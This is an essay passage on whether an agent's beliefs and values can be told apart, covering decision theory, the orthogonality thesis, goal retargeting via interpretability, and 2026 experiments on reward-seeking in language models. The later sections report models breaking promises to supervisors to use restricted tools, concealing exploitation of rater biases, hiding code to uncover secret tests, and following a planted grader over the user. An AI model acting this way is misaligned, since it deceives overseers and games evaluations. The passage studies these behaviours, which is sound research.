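Decision theorists disagree about whether to insist on this. Leonard Savage's theory assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, while Richard Jeffrey's assigns both to whole possible worlds. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* points out that the technical difference matters little as long as the consequences include everything the agent may care about. Some chess players care whether they beat a worthy opponent, so "a win against a careless opponent" can be a separate consequence. Ruling out the exchange therefore requires an assumption about what the agent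 values.

Taylor credits the general idea to Abram Demski, whose post *Probability is real and value is complex* credits Scott Garrabrant, Vladimir Nesov, Jeffrey, and Ethan Bolker. Demski draws each event as an arrow. Its horizontal part is the event's probability, and its vertical part is the probability times the expected utility if the event happens, so the arrow's slope is the expected utility. Rotating all the arrows together changes both probabilities and utilities. As long as no arrow turns past the vertical, the order of the events by expected utility stays the same.

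In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between two paths in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth +1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5, and the right path to a village, worth +0.5. Going left is worth 0.25 on average and going right −0.25. A rotation of 30 degrees changes these values to 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the probability of being in Left World is now 25% for a traveller who goes left and 69% for one who goes right, as if the choice of path were evidence about which world it is.

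Demski agrees that this correlation is weird, but considers it cheating to adopt axioms such as Savage's just to rule it out. Still, the weirdness seems a good reason to prefer the unrotated description. Taylor's version is harder to dismiss because it leaves the world independent of the action.

### The preferences of an imperfect planner

So far we have assumed that the agent always chooses the best action given its beliefs and values. If it can make mistakes, its choices reveal even less about them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward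 function.

Consider a person who loses most games of chess. All of these pairs produce exactly the same moves:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tries to get the reward, with ordinary human mistakes | Winning |
| Does what the first planner would do for the opposite reward | Losing |
| Makes this person's moves whatever the reward | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move this person would make |
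| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move this person would make |

Simplicity does not single out the first pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs need little more than the policy itself, so they are close to this minimum. The second pair is about as simple as the first because it only adds two minus signs.

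Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the last three, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each bias is. Armstrong later restated this argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, saying that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. Critics reply that the sensible pair could still be the shortest way to generate the policy, since a short program can produce a great deal of information. They add that, by similar reasoning, physicists could not separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe. These objections are fair, but they don't show that simplicity can distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose.

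Watching the person in more situations doesn't help either, because a planner can fit any policy, even one that covers every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many such assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about each other's motives.

### The orthogonality thesis

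An agent could have separate beliefs and values even if its behaviour can't show where the beliefs end and the values begin. The orthogonality thesis is about which kinds of agent are possible, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes two versions of it. The weak version holds that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong version adds that such an agent need not be complicated or defective, because pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

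Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have little trouble working out how to make lots of them. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same factual questions, so it could be just as good at answering them. The orthogonality thesis excludes goals that nobody could work out how to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. It covers the whole range of possible designs, so finding one design that can't have a certain goal doesn't refute it.

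Hand-written game programs fit the thesis that beliefs and values can be told apart, since the same search procedure can look for a forced win or a forced loss. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives a general reason to expect knowledge and goals to behave differently. Minds that predict well will tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, but minds that are good at steering events may steer them toward different outcomes.

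### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and its opposite, the "diagonality thesis" that final goals converge as intelligence increases. She argues for an "obliqueness thesis", in which agents do not tend to divide into values that stay fixed and beliefs that converge on the truth. Some parts of an agent change as it gets smarter but do not converge across agents.

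One of her arguments is that an agent's values change as it becomes more intelligent. Nobody can calculate exact expected utilities in a complex world, so a less intelligent agent will probably have inconsistent preferences. Others can exploit such an agent by offering a series of trades, each of which it accepts, that together leave it worse off. This gives the agent reason to make its preferences more consistent as it gets smarter.

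Taylor models this process with logical induction, an algorithm in which programs bet on mathematical statements and the market prices serve as probabilities. If some statements are about how good an outcome is, further reasoning changes their prices too. The prices become more consistent, but where they settle can depend on where they started, because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Taylor sees no clean way to divide such a system into a part that learns and a part that only assigns value.

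Another argument is that we state a goal in terms of the things we think exist, and learning can change what we think exists. For example, someone who wants a particular arrangement of rooms in a house may discover that the house has more rooms than they thought, and that the rooms connect differently. They then have to translate the old goal to fit the new facts, and there may be several ways to do so. Taylor thinks advances in physics cause the same problem for human values, and knows of no satisfactory general method of translation.

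These arguments count more against the strong thesis than against the weak one. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor accepts that some design may allow any goal, but argues that almost none of the designs we meet do. In her example, training an agent to play Minecraft by rewarding it only for beating the game fails in practice, whereas rewarding it for exploring and gathering resources makes it much more likely to win. This shows that some goals are easier to train than others, which matters to anyone who creates agents by training them. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's strong thesis, which concerns the thinking an agent has to do once it has a goal.

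Taylor also points out that the paperclip example works because a strange belief can stand in for a strange value. Yudkowsky asks readers to believe that aliens will pay for paperclips, rather than to want paperclips.

### Evidence from interventions and learning

An experimenter can change the agent's situation and see when its choice changes. In the trap example, suppose the experimenter controls the share of careless opponents and the agent knows that share. An agent that values every win at 1 should switch to the trap when more than 60% of opponents are careless. An agent that values wins against careless opponents at only 1/2, and other wins at 1, should switch at 75%. Varying the share therefore distinguishes the two agents, although both choose the solid move at 50%.

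The experiment assumes that the agent knows the true share of careless opponents. An agent that always doubles the odds of a careless opponent and halves the value of beating one also switches at 60%. The experimenter therefore has to fix either the agent's beliefs or its values to measure the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the reverse method, in which an agent with a known utility chooses between two treatments, and the experimenter infers its beliefs about their effects from the point at which it switches. The general-agents theorem also depends on the experimenter setting the goal.

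Seeing how an agent learns from a single move does little to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose the opponent makes a move that careful players make four times as often as careless ones. An agent that gave equal probability to a careless and a careful opponent now gives them 1/5 and 4/5, while one that began with 2/3 and 1/3 now has 1/3 and 2/3. The odds of a careless opponent are still twice as high for the second agent, so halving the utility still hides the difference. A long record of games is more useful. If half of a thousand opponents were careless, an agent that learns from frequencies won't keep expecting two thirds of them to be.

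An agent's internal structure can also help us tell its beliefs from its values when its choices don't. Leela, for example, represents the probability of a draw separately from the value of a draw. Doubling the probability and halving the value would leave their product unchanged, but the new probability would no longer match how often Leela's games are drawn. This check isn't possible for AlphaGo Zero, which combines everything into a single value. In the Sokoban network, the same activity serves as both prediction and value, so we couldn't decide which to call it even if we knew all the weights.

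### Fixed rules and open environments

In chess, we can mostly tell a player's beliefs apart from its values. The rules determine what follows from each move, and a strong player's predictions about moves must agree with them. If we also assume that the player cares only about the result, we can't explain the same moves with a different combination of beliefs and values, except by changing the player's beliefs about the opponent, which we can test against a record of games. In an engine that searches, the code picks the move with the highest score, so we also know how the engine chooses moves. We therefore can't describe a winning engine as one that has the goal of losing but chooses the worst moves for that goal.

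The fixed rules don't establish that a trained network is optimizing only for the game's result, since it may have learned a substitute goal, like the maze agent that went to the corner. But an experimenter who knows the rules can construct positions to test whether it has. The argument from changing concepts is also weak here, because checkmate means the same thing to a beginner and a champion.

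In open environments, even correct beliefs about everything seen so far may not be enough to predict an agent's choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call an agent "grounded" if it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. They imagine a grounded medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They then ask what it would choose if a second drug held patients' blood pressure fixed.

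Two models of the disease fit all of the AI's earlier experience. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of these new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. We know the AI's values and that its beliefs about its training environment are correct, but we can't tell which treatment it will choose. Chess avoids this problem because its rules cover every legal position, including ones nobody has played.

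Uncertainty about what the AI wants makes prediction harder still. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much better the AI could think treatment 1 is than treatment 0 for the new patients, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| What the observer knows about the AI's goal | Possible difference |
|---|---|
| It wants exactly the measured health outcome | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| When the measured outcome is good, its own goal is met at least 90% of the time | −0.64 to 0.82 |
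| Nothing | −1 to 1 |

Interventions carry over to open environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent is easier to predict in a new environment if it is grounded in several others where experimenters have changed different variables. Internal evidence may carry over too, if researchers can find a prediction inside the agent and check it against events. But the observer must still assume something about how the agent's goal relates to what they can measure. Without such an assumption, as in the last row of the table, the AI's past choices don't rule out either treatment.

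## Retargeting the goals of general agents

If developers can't determine an agent's goal from its choices, they could instead look inside the agent and set the goal directly. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth argues that, with good enough tools for reading a network, developers could find the part that searches for plans and point it at a goal of their choice. This would be like editing the line in a chess program that makes checkmate a win.

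### Pointing a search at a concept

The proposal assumes that the network has formed a concept that would make a good goal, such as human values or what the user intends. Wentworth expects this if the "natural abstraction hypothesis" is true. The hypothesis is roughly that different minds learning about the same world arrive at similar concepts. The proposal also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search inside the network. Wentworth's follow-up, *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, compares this search to route-finding. The same procedure works for any start and destination, and it can call itself on smaller problems. For example, it can start planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by looking for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

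If both assumptions hold, the developers would identify the concept and the search, then rewire the search or set its input so that it targets the concept. This would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting an agent to pursue the goal its designers chose, but the designers would still have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue, which is called outer alignment.

Wentworth admits several difficulties. The developers would probably have to compose the target from the network's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and "user intention" may be easier to express this way than "human values". They would also have to repeat the procedure during training, starting while the search is only partly formed, so that an agent with a bad goal doesn't emerge first. Wentworth would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The method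 has still remained central to his work, and *The Plan* (2025) still ends with looking through an AI's concepts for a good target and retargeting the search.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions the first assumption. A network learns concepts only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of what we care about may be too imprecise to serve as a goal. The model that merged the red and green squares is an extreme case, because nobody could set red as the goal of its search.

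### Heuristics that fit only one goal

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disputed the second assumption in the replies to Wentworth's post. He argued that a network can't consider $10^{100}$ plans and pick the best. It might consider ten, or a million, so most of the work is in coming up with those plans. If the habits that generate plans all serve the old goal, changing the goal used to pick the final plan may have little effect.

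The two of them argued the point over A*, a standard search algorithm. In a maze, A* explores the square $n$ with the lowest

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach the square and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the steps still to go. Shah's objection is that in a powerful system the estimate $h$ would be highly specific to one goal, and it is unclear how anyone would replace it. Wentworth answered that a program can generate such estimates for itself by solving an easier version of the problem. If we ignore the walls, the distance to the goal on a grid is

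$$h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

Adding the number of columns and rows between a square and the goal gives an estimate of the distance, so a square three columns and four rows away gets an estimate of 7. If the goal moves, the same formula immediately gives the new estimate. Wentworth's own example, straight-line distance, works the same way. Heuristics like these depend on the environment but not on the goal.

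Game-playing networks contain both parts that work for many goals and parts that work for only one. The Sokoban network's weights for extending a path work for a target on any square, which is the kind of generality Wentworth needs. Shah had in mind the goal-specific kind, such as the evaluation functions of chess and Go engines. Another commenter asked what would happen if someone retargeted Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. That goal is already met on the first move, since players never have more than the eight pawns they start with, but keeping as many as possible to the end would work as an example. The search could use the new goal, but the evaluation function would be useless and the endgame tables would need recomputing. The Hex networks support this, since they lost every misère game despite searching with the correct rules.

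The commenter expected retargeted agents to lose to specialised ones for this reason, by about as much as an older kind of machine learning loses to modern deep learning. One reply was that developers could retarget all the relevant systems, so the retargeted ones would not have to compete with specialised ones. Another, from Wentworth's side, was that an AI with only specialised heuristics would not be general enough to be the main danger. The 11×11 Hex network supports a position between the commenter's and Wentworth's, because it needed retraining for the opposite goal but then won almost every game.

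### Which goal to replace

A general search that calls itself to solve subproblems has many goals at once, because each subproblem has its own. Shah asked what retargeting would mean for a system in which one part sets subgoals and another part solves them. Wentworth answered that only the "outermost call", which all the other calls serve, should change. The system would still set subgoals to reach the new target. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure and that his objection about efficiency didn't clearly apply to it. But he still expected real systems to rely mainly on what they had learned about familiar tasks.

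They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted that it would be easy, even for someone who fully understood the brain and could edit it. Wentworth thought it possible and listed tasks that one colleague had taken on in a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. This is good evidence that people can plan for arbitrary subgoals. But the colleague presumably took on all these tasks as parts of the same job, so they provide little evidence about whether the outermost goal is stored somewhere an editor could change it. Wentworth also conceded that most people act mostly on habit, and that a person with a hard-wired target would be quite unlike a normal human.

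Shah's other objection is that retargeting needs nearly perfect interpretability tools. Even a partial reading of a network can help in debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue before a judge, because one AI might show that the other is thinking about making pathogens. But a partial reading of a search gives no safe way to rewire it. *Searching for Search* adds that researchers don't have a clear idea of what a learned search would look like, since possible search algorithms vary much more than the usual examples suggest. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards methods it can test on practical tasks, according to its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

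Developers could also use the same idea just to read the target, which is less demanding than changing it. If they saw that a network's search was aimed at the wrong goal, they could go back to an earlier stage of training and try again.

### Agents built with a goal input

Designers could write the search themselves instead of having to find it. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, from a 2022 research programme under Wentworth, describes an agent that resembles EfficientZero but has separate parts. Its world model is trained only to predict observations. A utility function scores sequences of the model's hidden states, and ordinary code searches for the actions that lead to the highest score. A programmer can change the goal by replacing the utility function.

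The proposal is for the agent to work out the utility function from its own knowledge of a particular person, the operator. For each candidate $U$, it measures how good the operator's policy $\pi$ is at achieving $U$, compared with policies $\pi'$ drawn at random:

$$g(\pi, U) = -\log \Pr_{\pi'}\bigl[\text{$\pi'$ achieves more of $U$ than $\pi$ does}\bigr]$$

The method gives the highest probability to candidates that are simple and have a high $g$. If a weak chess player wins one game in five, nearly every random policy wins less often, so $g$ is high for the goal of winning. Nearly every random policy also loses more often, so $g$ is close to zero for the goal of losing. The method therefore favors the sensible interpretation that the player is trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that simplicity alone could not single out this interpretation and that a normative assumption was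 needed. Here, that assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

The design's proposers list some weaknesses. A system trained as a whole may be more capable, because its world model, search and goal can adapt to each other, though they answer that a modular system may need less data. The search also needs learned heuristics to be fast. These learn to predict the search's output under one utility function, so changing the function would leave them out of date, as it would Stockfish's evaluation. The heuristics might also develop goals of their own. One proposer came to think that this kind of problem was the main one, and another came to doubt that general AI would have such an architecture.

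*Goals selected from learned knowledge* suggests an approach that doesn't depend on this architecture. The system first learns all kinds of representations by any method, and the developers then choose its goals from among them. KataGo's komi input shows that a network can use an explicit goal that varied during training, but only within the range that training covered. Today's language models come closer to general agents because people can describe almost any goal in a prompt.

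### A language model finds its way through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a goal and a world model in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid, between 7×7 and 15×15 squares, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It reasoned in words and then chose one step. The researchers could calculate the best step from any square, so they knew when the model chose a worse one.

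The model's steps were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association in favour of the stated goal. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included a long explanation of how keys work and a statement that a door could not be opened without one.

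To find the model's internal map, researchers trained probes on its activity just before it began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70 to 75% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39.1% on 11×11 grids. The decoded maps usually marked the true goal square as the goal, but they also marked some of its neighbours and were vague about walls. The square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one. After the model had reasoned, map accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next step rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

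The decoded map helps distinguish errors caused by a false belief from errors caused by a weak goal. A step that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the map decoded from the model's activity. This was true of 57.9% of mistaken steps on average, so many errors seem to come from a poor map, with the goal intact. But some mistaken steps will match a wrong map by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good. The model's steps also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one overall (97.3% against 90.1% on the smallest grids), so the model must have used information that the probe missed.

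The researchers then tried to change the model's choice by activation patching. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal step in common. They copied activity from one run into the other at the grid's symbols, at only the changed symbols, or at the tokens just before or after the reasoning:

| Layers patched | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer (7, 15 or 23) | The chosen step changed in 0 of 456 runs |
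| All layers together | The chosen step changed every time at the sites where patching worked |
| Control pairs with the same best step | The chosen step stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

All-layer patching worked at the grid's symbols and at the token just before the answer, but not at the other sites. These successes are less informative than they sound, because replacing everything the network computes at the grid's symbols amounts to showing it the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer comes close to copying the answer. The 456 failures are more informative. Although a probe could read the map from one layer, no edit to a single tested layer redirected the agent. In the maze network, by contrast, editing a single number could redirect the mouse. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many layers.

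This is discouraging about the tools for Wentworth's proposal, but it doesn't test the main idea, because every patch changed the position of the goal or the agent while the instruction to reach the goal stayed the same. A closer test would keep the grid fixed, tell the model to reach the key in one run and the goal square in the other, and look for activity that carries over only the difference in instructions when patched from one run into the other.

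### Values that hide what they refer to

Suppose a programming assistant can write a piece of code with a loop or with a list comprehension, a more compact form of the same thing. One assistant simply prefers comprehensions. Another wants to write whatever its grader rewards, where the grader is the automatic process that scores its work, and it believes with 90% confidence that the grader rewards comprehensions. If $p$ is that confidence, the second assistant gives a comprehension the value $p$ and a loop the value $1-p$:

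| | Prefers comprehensions | Wants what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Values now (comprehension, loop) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Values after learning that the grader probably rewards loops | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 |

Even a perfectly accurate probe of the assistants' present values can't tell them apart. The second assistant's goal refers to something in its world model, and the value contains only the result of looking it up. To find the goal, an experimenter has to change the assistant's belief about that thing and see whether the value changes. The same is true of any goal Wentworth would want to install. A search aimed at "what the user intends" gives different values to the same action for different users, so the link to that concept defines the goal.

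### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on large language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They set out to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. To instil a belief about the grader, they trained the model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks in which that belief was true. Stating it in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI systems respond, so the model could not copy a described behaviour.

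One belief at a time gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted them. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature while the developer prefers its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), compares how often each copy's work shows the feature:

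$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

Here $r_1$ is the share of the first copy's work that shows the feature, and $r_2$ is the same share for the second copy. A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader.

They applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

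| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later model was much more sensitive to the grader. In 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as loops and quotation marks, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little.

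To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to satisfy a known authority. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the correct authority every time. A model that another group had trained to cheat on tests also sided with the grader more than the original model did, and the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This resembles the devaluation experiments with rats. Nobody trained the late model to keep promises in the second condition. Its behaviour changed because it learned a new fact about the grader. So at least part of its goal was functionally separate from its beliefs about how to achieve it, and that goal referred to the grader. Different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choice, but the experiment works around this problem because the researchers control the belief and measure the choice. They have to assume that the documents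 changed the intended belief and little else. This assumption holds only roughly, since both sets of documents made the early model break fewer promises than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies removes the effects that the sets have in common.

The measure does not identify the model's final goal. An agent might please its grader because approval is its goal, or to protect some other goal from further training, and Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The results also apply only to the situations tested, which were mostly coding.

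### Looking for the grader inside the network

Other work from 2026 has looked for representations of the grader in models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report two results from Anthropic. In about 5% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish environments that are easy to cheat in from others, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

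A drop in reward after steering is evidence that the model uses the representation, but the model may still value the grader's approval and have only lost track of the grader, as the maze agent seemed to lose track of the cheese when researchers subtracted the cheese direction. One could check by asking the steered model what the grader rewards. If it answers correctly but no longer acts on the answer, the edit has probably changed something closer to the model's goal.

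Researchers can also practise on models whose goals they know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that rate its answers, and to conceal that it does so. Four teams had investigated the original in an auditing game. Researchers could also use such a model to test Wentworth's first and last steps. They could look for its concept of the raters' biases, try to substitute a different concept, and see whether the model pursues the new one in situations that nobody prepared.

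### Where the comparison with games breaks down

No move in chess can alter the win condition. A language model's training has many graders instead of a single win condition, and each grader is part of the world the model acts in. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. AlphaZero can't do anything comparable, because the program that scores its games accepts only legal moves from the players.

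A chess engine also gets its rules from an exact program, so search can correct a bad evaluation by playing moves out, whereas a language model has to predict the effects of most actions itself. Arghal and colleagues could separate false beliefs from weak goals only because their grid had exact rules and was fully visible. When they hid parts of the grid, both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps and headed for known dead ends, so they left the partly hidden grids out of the study. For most of the work people give to language models, nobody can calculate the best next step. The general-agents theorem implies that an agent able to pursue enough goals must have an accurate world model, but these failures suggest that current models don't meet the theorem's conditions even in a small maze.

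KataGo has an input used only for komi, whereas a language model receives its goal as text, mixed with facts, examples and other people's requests. It is easy to give the model a new task without retraining it, and in that sense its knowledge is already separate from its goals. But the prompt may set only a subgoal. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model returned 4. If the user had asked for an even number, the same answer would have appeared to follow the user's request.
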